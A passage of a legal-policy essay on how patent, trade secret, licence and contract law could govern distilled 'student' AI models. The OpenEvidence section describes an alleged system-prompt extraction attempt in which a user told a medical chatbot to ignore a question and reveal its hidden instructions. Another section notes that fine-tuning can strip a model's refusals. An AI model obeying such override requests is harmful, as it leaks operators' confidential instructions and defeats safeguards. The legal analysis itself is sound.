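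Some lawyers are more optimistic. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues suggest claiming the process of generating outputs from a new and inventive teacher and training a student on them. A "product-by-process" claim, which defines a product by how it is made, could also cover the student itself. They acknowledge that infringement would be hard to detect, and suggest building watermarks into the claims.

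Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, is much more sceptical and writes that patents in this area seldom meet two legal requirements. The first is eligibility, a frequent problem for software because US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. The second is enablement, which requires the patent to teach specialists how to make and use the invention. Enablement would be especially awkward for T's owner, which would have to publish details it now keeps secret.

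Describing the invention by its function would not avoid this. The law firm Finnegan warns that a functional claim to a neural network covers only the structure the patent discloses and its equivalents, so drawing the network as a "black box" may not be enough. A patent on "any model that behaves like T" would therefore be unlikely to succeed. The leading AI companies have not brought patent claims over distillation, according to IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices*. Patents may protect particular training methods, but they are unlikely to give T's owner control over everything trained on T's answers.

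### Writing a regulated model as a list of elements

Suppose a regulator described T as a patent lawyer would, using four elements: capability, architecture, weights and safeguards. Another model would be covered only if it had each element or an equivalent.

If safeguards were part of the test, anyone could escape the rule by fine-tuning T until it stopped refusing dangerous requests, because a model trained to comply has the opposite of T's safeguard. The most dangerous version of T would then fall outside the rule. The rule should therefore require safeguards in covered models but not use them to decide which models are covered.

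Architecture is a weak element too. If the regulator specified T's exact size and layout, a smaller student would not match. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, for example, has a very different design from R1. If the regulator specified only the general kind of network, almost every modern language model would match. Adding the size of the training run would not cover the students either. If the element were "trained with more than 10^26 operations", each student's 3×10^24 would be only 3% of the threshold. Treating that as equivalent would eliminate the element, which *Warner-Jenkinson* forbids.

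That leaves capability and weights. Capability covers the function, such as finding flaws in software, and the result, such as how often the model succeeds. The weights determine the way the model performs the function. The outcome for the five example models depends on how precisely the regulator defines "way".

| Model | Function and result | Way | Outcome if "way" means the detailed calculation | Outcome if "way" means the general method |
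|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Very close to T | T's calculation with rounded numbers | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tune | Usually close, depending on the new training | Mostly T's calculation | Covered, unless the new training was very heavy | Covered if it keeps T's capability |
| Heavy student | May match T on some tasks | Unknown | Equivalence not proved | Covered if it matches on the regulated tasks |
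| Light student | May match T on some tasks | Unknown | Equivalence not proved | Covered if it matches on the regulated tasks |
| Independent model | Matches T's benchmark scores | Unknown | Equivalence not proved | Covered if the benchmarks test the regulated tasks |

All five models work the same way in general terms, because each uses weights to calculate the probability of the next token, but two models trained from different starting weights almost never work the same way in detail. Steuben's and Shibuya's experts had the same kind of disagreement about the valve, but they could take the machines apart to see how they worked. Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, so the regulator could seldom prove that a student's detailed calculation was equivalent to T's.

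Drugs raise a similar problem. In *Mylan* (2017), the Federal Circuit observed that a compound can pass the test of function, way and result and still differ substantially in structure. Its example was aspirin and ibuprofen, which relieve pain in much the same way but are different molecules. A student model may likewise work much as its teacher does but differ in structure, and the regulator would have to choose which kind of similarity matters. The regulator would also need detailed evidence. In *VLSI* (2023), the same court reversed a $675 million verdict because the expert testimony on equivalence was not detailed enough. Both cases appear in a digest by the law firm Klarquist.

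Neither definition of "way" separates the students from the independent model, because the doctrine compares products regardless of their origin. The regulator could add "trained on T's outputs" as an element, in the style of a product-by-process claim. The independent model would then fall outside the rule, but the rule would become a lineage test and require evidence of how a model was trained, which is hard to obtain.

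Whether a rule should cover an independently developed model depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to stop people from using AI to build weapons should cover it, because a model with T's dangerous abilities is just as dangerous if its maker never used T. But covering it does nothing to stop a foreign laboratory from benefiting from the work of T's owner. Independent developers can infringe a patent because the patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly over the invention itself, but no regulator has a comparable reason to give T's owner a monopoly on T's level of ability.

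### Who would publish the claim

A company can read a competitor's patent before it designs a product, but T's weights and architecture are secret, so a rule covering "T and its equivalents" would give other developers nothing to compare their models with. The regulator would need to publish a substitute for the patent claim, which could name the regulated tasks, the tests, the score that counts as a match and the permitted margin of error. It might have to keep some dangerous test questions private, but it could still publish sample questions and offer to test a model before release.

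The entry would also need an expiry or review date. Patents expire, and under *Warner-Jenkinson* courts judge equivalence at the time of the infringement. If the regulator did the same with a fixed description of T, the rule would cover more and more independent models as the industry improved, and eventually ordinary ones.

A court could use a law's drafting history as it uses a patent application's record. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 contained a similarity test, which the legislature later dropped. If the governor had signed the bill, a court following *Festo* would have presumed that similar performance alone did not bring a model under the law. A regulator could still have argued that a new copying technique was unforeseeable when the legislature changed the text, but not that distillation was, because researchers had named it nine years earlier.

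The reverse doctrine suggests exempting models that fit the words of a rule but lack what made the original dangerous. For example, a student that started from random weights may lack an ability that its teacher had only suppressed, but a rule covering everything trained on the teacher's outputs would still include that student. The Federal Circuit has never upheld a defence under the reverse doctrine, so a maker could not safely rely on judges to create this exemption. The regulator would do better to write it into the rule and state what the maker has to prove. *Steuben* offers a possible procedure, in which the accuser first proves a literal match, the accused then presents evidence of a different principle, and the accuser can respond to that evidence.

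### Proposals and objections

Scholars of distillation do not seem to have proposed the doctrine of equivalents as a test for regulated models. The nearest proposal borrows from criminal procedure. US courts often exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, calling it "fruit of the poisonous tree". *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) would adapt this idea to models "principally derived" from earlier ones. A court would consider how much of the new model's training data came from the earlier model's outputs and whether those outputs gave it a core capability.

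The heavy student would probably qualify on quantity, since its maker used 40% of its training operations on T's answers. The light student might qualify if its 5% had given it an important ability, as 920 of R1's solutions did for a Qwen model. Unlike the doctrine of equivalents, this proposal can distinguish the students from the independent model, but a court would need the training records to apply it.

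Critics could object that the doctrine is too confused to copy. Lim, in *Judging Equivalents*, describes it as simple to state but extremely controversial to apply, and tries to explain its incoherence and its decline after nearly 150 years. Black's complaint about unpredictable boundaries would be more serious for AI controls, because violating an export control can be a crime, whereas a patent infringer normally faces damages or an order to stop. Supporters could reply that a rule that ignores equivalents is easy to evade, since changing a single weight produces a different file. A regulator can also reduce the uncertainty by classifying a model at its maker's request, before anyone risks a penalty. This would work well for quantised copies and light fine-tunes, where an examiner can compare the weights. It would work much less well for student models, because the regulator would have no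 better way than the maker to establish how the model works.

Another objection is that the doctrine ignores how the maker obtained the teacher's answers. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which examines copyright, trade secrets and contracts, argues that the legal stakes depend on how the maker gained access to the teacher. Guan would likewise treat authorised, independent and illicit distillation differently, which a test of equivalence cannot do. The objection is a good reason not to use equivalence to punish misconduct, but it matters much less for a safety rule.

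## Trade secret law: OpenEvidence, Compulife and products derived from a secret

Unlike the doctrine of equivalents, trade secret law depends on how a maker learned about the original product. Two companies can use the same secret formula if each worked it out honestly, but a company that got it by theft or deceit can be liable even for a product that differs from the original. Trade secret law therefore combines a conduct test (how the company got the secret) with a lineage test (whether its product derives from that secret).

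### What the owner has to prove

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Most states have similar laws based on a model called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. An owner who sues has to prove three things:

1. The information has economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
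3. The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it, and knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means or in breach of a duty.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024) notes that the federal Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and other lawful ways of acquiring information from this category. Reverse engineering means starting with a finished product and working out how its maker built it.

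Hrdy, in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, lists a closed model's algorithms, code, training data and architecture as possible trade secrets. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks the weights easily qualify too. Selling access to the model does not necessarily end the secrecy. Hrdy points out that courts have still treated source code as secret after a company sold the program widely, because customers receive a version that is hard to read. A company that publishes its weights gives up their secrecy, so trade secret law can protect T's weights but not R1's.

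### Compulife and the 43 million quotes

Compulife sells life insurance comparisons to insurance agents. Its encrypted database combines many insurers' rates, including some that are not yet public. Anyone could get unlimited free quotes from the database on a public website. A group of competitors led by David Rutstein obtained the data in two ways.

In 2011 Rutstein emailed Compulife and claimed to have an account through one of its customers. Its staff thought he was the customer's web designer and sent him code that connected his own websites to the database. The trial judge eventually held that this misrepresentation was enough to make the group liable.

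In 2016 the group used a bot to collect quotes from the public website. The bot sent more than 800,000 requests in four days, covering every combination of age, sex, health and other details for one postcode in New York and one in Florida. An expert witness estimated that it collected 43.5 million quotes. She also found Compulife's digital watermarks in the quotes on the group's own site.

The first trial judge rejected the claim about the bot because every quote was public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. The database as a whole was secret, and the court held that taking enough of its public pieces to make up a "substantial portion" can amount to taking the secret compilation itself. The court also held that using a bot can be improper even if a person could lawfully make each request by hand. It relied on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont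 chemical plant and took pictures that might have revealed a secret process. The court in that case found their method improper even though they broke no aviation rule.

Compulife won the second trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result in 2024. Nobody knew what share of the database the bot had taken, and estimates of the number of quotes ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million. Brasher (2024), in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, relied instead on the commercial effect. Compulife's revenue had fallen, and the group had taken enough to pose a "competitive threat". A court that applied this test to distillation would consider how much the teacher model's answers helped the student model compete, and those answers could be enough even if they were a small share of the student's training data.

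Diaz and colleagues, who represented one of the defendants, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. They argued that collecting public information cannot become unlawful just because a machine does it faster than a person. In February 2025, the Court declined to hear the case. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), the Court had not interpreted the Defend Trade Secrets Act in the nearly ten years since Congress passed it. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

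The Compulife court did not decide whether mass querying can count as reverse engineering, the main question for distillation, because the defendants did not argue that they had reverse engineered anything. Judge Brasher also stressed that scraping is often legitimate, and that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work.

### OpenEvidence and the hidden prompt

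OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. The main secret it claimed was its system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the software combines with each user's question.

According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie posed as a medical professional in Florida to register, using that person's identification number. OpenEvidence gives licensed professionals unlimited access but allows members of the public only two questions a week. He then allegedly made dozens of attempts to trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions, at one point typing "Haha pwned!!" In one attempt, he asked about the side effects of a drug, then told the chatbot to ignore the question and asked for its system prompt.

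OpenEvidence did not say that he had obtained the prompt, and acknowledged that the full extent of what Pathway obtained "remains unclear". Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case as speculation meant to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025).

One of OpenEvidence's arguments would weaken a trade secret claim over distillation. OpenEvidence accepted that competitors may test a chatbot's ordinary answers to compare them with their own product's, and likened this to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It objected only to someone sneaking in to get the recipe. Testing a model is different from training on its answers, but it is hard to argue that answers are secret if competitors may freely collect and study them.

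The case ended before the court ruled on these points. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025. It planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence then settled a third suit, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports. Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case. In November, two of OpenEvidence's rivals told the judge that OpenEvidence had used the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

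### Whether a model's answers are part of its secret

Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim against mass distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law, because anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so they are hard to describe as secret. He distinguishes *Compulife* because it involved a private database and copied code. He thinks a claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained something customers cannot normally see, such as full private reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens.

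Tishler can easily imagine a court extending *Compulife* to distillation. Under the theory she describes, the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent billions of dollars developing and chose to offer only through a controlled service. Each answer is public, like each insurance quote in *Compulife*, but a huge collection of answers may let a competitor rebuild the secret.

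Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, argues that the exception for reverse engineering protects only someone who holds a product free of restrictions. API customers accept terms that usually forbid training a competing model on the answers. On this view, a customer who knowingly breaks those terms loses the exception, and one who also uses false accounts or hides where the queries come from has used improper means.

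Legal Layer also contains the best objection to its own argument. The bot in *Compulife* copied records from a database, whereas a distiller infers how a product works by observing what it does, which is close to the definition of reverse engineering. Congress chose to protect reverse engineering, and if every breach of terms counted as misappropriation, a company could remove that protection with a standard-form contract. Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms create a duty of confidentiality, though she notes that some courts have treated a knowing breach of them as improper in itself.

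False accounts make it easier to prove improper means, because opening one is a misrepresentation, much like Rutstein's email. Lying to get information does not make the information secret, though, and a distiller with thousands of false accounts receives the same kind of answers as an honest customer. Each of Compulife's quotes came from the secret compilation, so the bot was rebuilding part of it. But T's answers are not pieces of its weights, and no known method can recover a working set of weights from them. Sokhansanj's view therefore seems stronger for ordinary answers, although no court has decided the point.

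Information is not a trade secret if competitors can readily work it out by proper means. This makes part of the analysis circular, because a judge may have to decide whether distillation is proper before deciding whether there is a secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) lists this among the questions that the OpenEvidence case left unanswered. National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that as AI tools get better at deducing hidden information, courts may decide that more of it is readily ascertainable and so unprotected.

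An owner may have a better claim over knowledge that never appears in the answers. Tishler gives the example of an engineer who leaves an AI company knowing which questions best draw out its model's abilities, and uses that knowledge to help a new employer distil the model. The list of questions could be a trade secret even if the answers are not. The owner would still need evidence of wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed for the second time xAI's suit against OpenAI over former employees, because asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

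### When a changed product still uses the secret

Once an owner has proved misappropriation, the defendant cannot escape liability by changing the product. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied this rule in *Mangren v. National Chemical* (1996), a case about a coating that stops rubber and plastic from sticking to moulds. Mangren's coating contained an unusual, degraded form of the polymer PTFE. A competitor that employed former Mangren staff sold a similar coating and argued that it had not used the secret because its formula was different.

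The court upheld a jury verdict for Mangren. It held that trade secret law covers modified and even new products if they are "substantially derived" from the secret, because the law's protection would otherwise be "hollow indeed". Justice Jackson had defended the doctrine of equivalents in *Graver Tank* in almost the same terms. Unlike Jackson's test, which depends on how closely two products resemble each other, the test in *Mangren* depends on whether the second product was substantially derived from the secret.

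The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential 1995 summary of US law, defines use broadly, as any exploitation likely to harm the owner or enrich the user. But it makes an exception if the secret contributed so little that the product really comes from other sources or from independent work. Neither *Mangren* nor the *Restatement* sets a minimum percentage for the secret's contribution.

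A court could ask what a student model's maker would have achieved without the teacher. DeepSeek's comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with and without training on R1's text is a rare example of the evidence needed. It suggests that R1 contributed substantially, even though its text was a tiny share of the student's training data. R1's weights and answers are public, so they were not secret. A rule based on substantial derivation could cover such a student, which a rule requiring a fixed minimum share of the training data would miss.

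An owner can rely on substantial derivation only after identifying a secret that someone misused. In the clearest case, a thief steals T's weights, runs the stolen copy and trains a student on its answers. The student contains none of T's weights, but its maker used a stolen secret to produce the training data. The owner would not have to show that the answers were secret. The law could therefore treat two students trained on identical text differently, depending on whether the text came from the stolen copy or from T's public API.

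#### Infringing goods in the European Union

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a rule for derived products. It defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. Making, selling, importing or exporting such goods is unlawful if the person knew, or ought to have known, about the misuse.

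Because the directive refers to the production process, a student trained on the answers of a stolen copy of T would probably qualify. Its maker used the secret during production, even if no trace of T's weights remains in the finished model. The directive does not define "significantly", so a court would again have to judge how much the secret contributed. It is also unclear whether a model is "goods". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that software supplied electronically with a permanent licence could be goods under a different directive. A downloadable model might fit that reasoning better than one available only through an API.

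European law also permits reverse engineering. Legal Layer writes that a contract can remove this permission. The directive allows that for products in a person's lawful possession, but its clause on products available to the public has no such exception. T's owner and a distiller could therefore disagree about which clause applies to an API that anyone can pay to use.

#### People who receive the model later

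In both systems, liability for a derived product depends partly on what each person knew. Tishler describes a startup that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled it from a closed model in breach of the owner's terms. The startup is liable under US law only if it knew or had reason to know that the model contained a misappropriated secret. Legal Layer warns companies to keep records of where their models came from, but accepts that it would be very hard to prove what a company knew if the maker had mixed and repackaged the data.

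An export control normally follows the item whoever holds it, but under trade secret law the same file can be unlawful for its maker to use and lawful for someone who downloaded it in good faith. That person's use can become unlawful once they learn of the theft, since the Act covers use by anyone who knows of it at the time. If the maker has published T's stolen weights, the weights may also stop being secret, which would leave the owner with claims against the thief but few against later users.

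### Restrictions that end with the head start

Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed expiry date and can last as long as it remains secret. But courts have often limited how long a wrongdoer must stop using one. They usually aim to remove the head start, which is the time the wrongdoer saved by not doing the work honestly.

In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing* (1965), former employees of the company now called 3M had built a competing precision tape recorder. 3M wanted a permanent injunction, while Winston opposed any injunction. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld one that lasted two years from the judgment, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop such a machine once 3M had revealed its secrets by selling its own. A permanent injunction would have protected 3M from competition it would have faced anyway.

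The Uniform Trade Secrets Act contains a similar rule. When a secret becomes public, a defendant can ask the court to end an injunction, but the court may extend it for a reasonable period to remove any advantage the defendant gained. The EU directive likewise requires a time-limited order to last long enough to eliminate the wrongdoer's commercial advantage. Courts do not always set an end date. In *Compulife*, the judge barred the group from using scraped quotes that were nearly five years old, because the group was still using them to attract customers.

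A regulator could use the head start to decide how long a teacher's restrictions should apply to its student. If the heavy student's maker would have needed nine more months to reach the same ability without T's answers, a restriction meant to cancel that advantage would last nine months. The head start would be difficult to estimate, and a court case could easily outlast it. The regulator could instead end the restriction when an honest developer releases a model of similar ability, because competitors can then reach that level without T.

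This approach suits a restriction meant to preserve a company's or a country's lead, but not a safety duty. A student model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after the maker's head start has ended, and a second model with the same ability makes the problem worse.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2019 it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part". In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that, according to the FTC, had combined faces from users' photos with public images to develop face recognition software. Everalbum agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with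 users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order covering images of its shoppers, which also required it to tell other companies holding the images to delete them and anything developed from them.

These orders apply inheritance strictly. Everalbum had to give up its models even if the users' photos were only part of the training data. The reasoning is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use, and that deleting the photos would achieve little if the company could keep what it had learned from them. Everalbum and Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled in either case on how far the FTC can take this remedy.

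The FTC imposed these orders to protect people whose personal data a company had misused. The orders give T's owner no right to have a student deleted. A regulator applying a new rule based on them would not have to measure how much the source contributed. But if the rule covered anything made "in part" from T's answers, it could force a maker to destroy a whole model because its training data included a few paragraphs from T. If the rule also covered every later model trained on the student's answers, the order could extend to a long chain of models whose makers had done nothing wrong.

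Deletion also does little once the public has downloaded the weights, because the maker can delete only its own copies. European judges can order the destruction of files that contain a trade secret, but they must consider whether the order is proportionate. They can sometimes order payment instead if someone acquired the secret innocently. A regulator could take the same approach and reserve deletion for makers who knew they were using stolen material.

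### The five models under trade secret law

The result for each example model depends mainly on how its maker gained access to T.

| Model | T's owner authorised the access and the use | Maker queried T through false accounts | Maker used stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | No claim | Not possible | Strong claim |
| Fine-tune | No claim | Not possible | Strong claim |
| Heavy student | No claim | Disputed, because T's answers may not be secret | Strong claim, if its maker queried the stolen copy |
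| Light student | No claim | Disputed for the same reason, and the 5% may have contributed too little | Depends on how much the 5% contributed |
| Independent model | No claim | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A thief who quantises or fine-tunes T's weights changes the secret, but under *Mangren*, the changes do not matter as long as the product substantially derives from the secret. Enough further training might reduce T's contribution to almost nothing, but the thief would probably struggle to prove this because they chose to start from T's weights.

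The heavy student shows the limit of a rule based on conduct. It used 40% of its training operations on T's answers, but T's owner has no trade secret claim if the student's maker had a contract that covered every query and allowed training on the answers. If the maker used an account in its own name but broke a term against training, the owner has a contract claim, and would also have a trade secret claim only under an argument like Legal Layer's.

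In one version of the example, the light student's maker used false accounts and so behaved worse than an honest licensee. The owner would still have to persuade a court that T's answers revealed a secret and that 5% of the training operations made a substantial difference. The owner might be able to prove the second point, since a small amount of a teacher's text can have a large effect. A rule modelled on the FTC's orders would cover both students without requiring proof of a substantial difference.

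The independent model is safe because the Act expressly allows independent derivation, whereas a patent owner could sue an independent inventor. If a court had barred the students' makers from using their models until their head start was over, they could cite the independent model's release as evidence that honest competitors had caught up.

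## Licences that follow a model into its students

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer keep them secret, so it has to rely on the licence that comes with the download. The owner of a closed model has terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. Some developers have worded their licences or terms to cover student models, which are trained on the original model's answers. To enforce such a clause, the developer has to show that it covers the student and binds the person who made or holds that model.

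### How open-weight licences define a derivative

Several well-known licences define a derivative model in the same or nearly the same way. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, used the definition in OpenRAIL-M, a 2022 licence that lets anyone use, change and share a model but forbids a list of harmful uses. The definition includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". DeepSeek used the same definition in one of its earlier licences. Google uses a close variant in its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover most of its Gemma family of open-weight models, and in its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover its medical models.

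The words "in order to" make the maker's purpose part of the test. A company that uses Gemma to write arithmetic exercises for training a very different kind of model could argue that it never meant to imitate Gemma. The research institute AI2 avoids this problem in its ImpACT licences, which cover "another model based on training data derived using our model weights", whatever the purpose. None of these definitions sets a minimum amount of training data.

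Anyone who distributes a student of Gemma, even only through an API, must include Google's list of prohibited uses in their own licence and give recipients a copy of Google's terms. If they break the terms, Google can end the agreement, and they must then delete both Gemma and the student. Google claims no rights in Gemma's answers, however, and does not treat them as derivatives. Its restrictions apply again only when someone uses the answers to train a model similar to Gemma.

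Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 contained the same ban and applied it to the model's outputs too. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped the ban three months later for Llama 3.1. Developers may now train any model on Llama's text, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". This rule applies whatever the developer's purpose, so a single Llama-written paragraph in the training data could in principle trigger it.

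The same revision also narrowed when a product must include a copy of the licence and a "Built with" notice. Llama 3's licence required both for any product that "uses" Llama, including another AI model, while Llama 3.1's requires them only for a product that "contains" it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a model trained on Llama's text may not incorporate Llama, in which case it must carry the Llama name but doesn't need the notice. Meta's acceptable use policy governs the use of Llama itself, so on a natural reading its restrictions do not pass to the student.

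Other developers have dropped such conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use, and the model card for *DeepSeek-R1* expressly allows "distillation for training other LLMs". DeepSeek also announced that customers could use its API's answers for distillation. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, another standard open source licence. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), this lets developers build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The older terms still cover earlier Gemma models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta chose Apache 2.0 in August for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from its larger Muse model.

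Duan (2026) proposes a stricter rule in *Output derivatives clause*. His ModelGo licence, published by the National University of Singapore, distinguishes modified versions of a model from "Extracted Models", which are trained on the model's output to behave like it. Both must stay under the same licence, and an extracted model must also carry a notice of its origin.

| Licence | Is a model trained on outputs a derivative? | What its maker must do when distributing it |
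|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes, if the aim is similar performance | Pass on the use restrictions |
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | Yes, if the aim is similar performance | Pass on the use restrictions and a copy of the terms |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | The licence bans training other language models on outputs | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Probably not | Begin the model's name with "Llama" |
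| ModelGo | It has its own category | Use the same licence and disclose the source |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Neither licence mentions outputs | Nothing |

### Terms of service for closed models

The owners of closed models mostly forbid training a student model instead of attaching conditions to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model, according to Legal Layer. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a page that tracks such clauses, quotes similar bans from AI21 and the video company Runway, which exempts customers who have its written consent.

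OpenAI's ban depends on the word "competing", and a customer that trains a small model to sort its own email is probably not competing with OpenAI. Google's ban can go further. Databricks, which offers Google's models to its customers, passes on a term against developing "a similar or competing product or service". A separate term forbids using outputs to "substitute, replace, or circumvent the use of a Google Model". That could cover a customer that trains an in-house model only to spend less on Google's API, which is one of the most common reasons for distilling.

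If a licence bans training students on a model, the model's owner does not need to define how similar a student must be to the teacher. But the ban sets no terms for a student trained in breach of it, so someone who downloads that student has no conditions from the teacher's licence to follow.

### Two sources in one student

Each model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has a base model under one licence and a teacher, R1, under another. R1's MIT licence adds no restrictions. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model, which it first released under an older, stricter licence, but it could still put R1 under the MIT licence because an owner can license its own work again on new terms.

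The base models belong to other companies. Four of the students started from Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which lets developers put different terms on a modified version if they keep the original notices and include a copy of the licence. The other two started from Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek put an MIT licence on those as well. On the day of release, Willison (2025) doubted in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* that this was compatible with Meta's terms.

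His doubt seems justified. The licences in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* both require the name of a model made with Llama to begin with "Llama", but the names of both students begin with "DeepSeek". DeepSeek discloses the original licences on its model card, but it cannot grant Meta's rights, so its MIT licence can cover only what DeepSeek added. Anyone who uses these two students may still have to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and a company with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the base model would need Meta's permission.

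Companies that redistribute the students have labelled their licences differently. NVIDIA lists both the MIT and Llama licences for the 8-billion-weight student and displays "Built with Llama". Unsloth AI's copy of the same student, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, has only the Llama 3.1 label. The AI search company Perplexity built *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* from the 70-billion-weight student. Its model card gives the licence as MIT and does not list Meta's, although the model derives from Meta's weights in two steps.

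These conflicts are mild because R1's licence is permissive. A developer who trains a student on two models with restrictive licences could find it impossible to comply with both. If a second developer copied Meta's naming rule but required a different word, a student trained on both developers' outputs would need a name that began with two different words. A student of a ModelGo model has to stay under the ModelGo licence, and if the student was built from an older Gemma model, Google's list of prohibited uses would have to apply too.

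A label also doesn't help if the maker does not disclose its sources. Duan writes that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so. An undisclosed teacher would be even harder to find than an undisclosed base model.

### Who a contract binds

US courts have often enforced contracts that restrict the use of material nobody owns. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on discs. Its licence limited the cheaper consumer version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence.

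Zeidenberg argued that federal copyright law overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Judge Easterbrook answered that copyright binds everyone, but a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and "strangers may do as they please". He added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc on the street.

*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) is closer to distillation. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for design software under a licence that banned reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, bought the product, studied it and released a similar one. The Federal Circuit upheld a jury's award of about $3.8 million for breach of contract, even though copyright law often permits reverse engineering. Judge Dyk dissented on this point, objecting that a seller could use a standard-form licence to take away freedoms that copyright law gives the public.

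Under these two decisions, T's owner could probably enforce a ban on distillation against its own customers. Other courts are less willing to enforce such terms. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim that Google had broken a lyrics website's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court treated this as essentially a copyright claim over songs the website did not own. An AI company that sues over answers it does not own could face the same objection.

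The remedies may also be weak. Hulse and colleagues think unauthorised distillation would probably breach a provider's terms, but leave open whether the provider could recover lost profits or stop people from using the student. Breaking a website's terms is also generally not a crime. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision in 2021 limited the federal computer crime law to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, so misusing permitted access is not enough.

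A contract also binds only those who have accepted it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that acceptance is hard to prove when a distiller works through intermediaries, layers of accounts or companies in several countries. One participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion among open source specialists, says that someone who downloads a model with its licence may accept a duty to share any student on the same terms. The participant adds that the terms do not reach someone who collects published answers, since that person may never have seen the licence.

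### Copyright in weights and outputs

A licence can bind people who never agreed to it if it rests on a property right. A copyright owner can stop anyone from copying a work, and a licence gives permission on certain conditions. Anyone who ignores the conditions has no permission. Open source software depends on this principle, which the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). To enforce a licence this way, a model's owner would need a similar right in the model's weights or answers.

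Copyright protects human expression, so it is doubtful that it covers a model's weights, which training software calculates. People choose the data and the architecture, but not the individual weights. Even if copyright did cover T's weights, a student contains none of them. Hulse and colleagues doubt that a student with a different architecture would retain enough of the teacher's expression to count as a copy.

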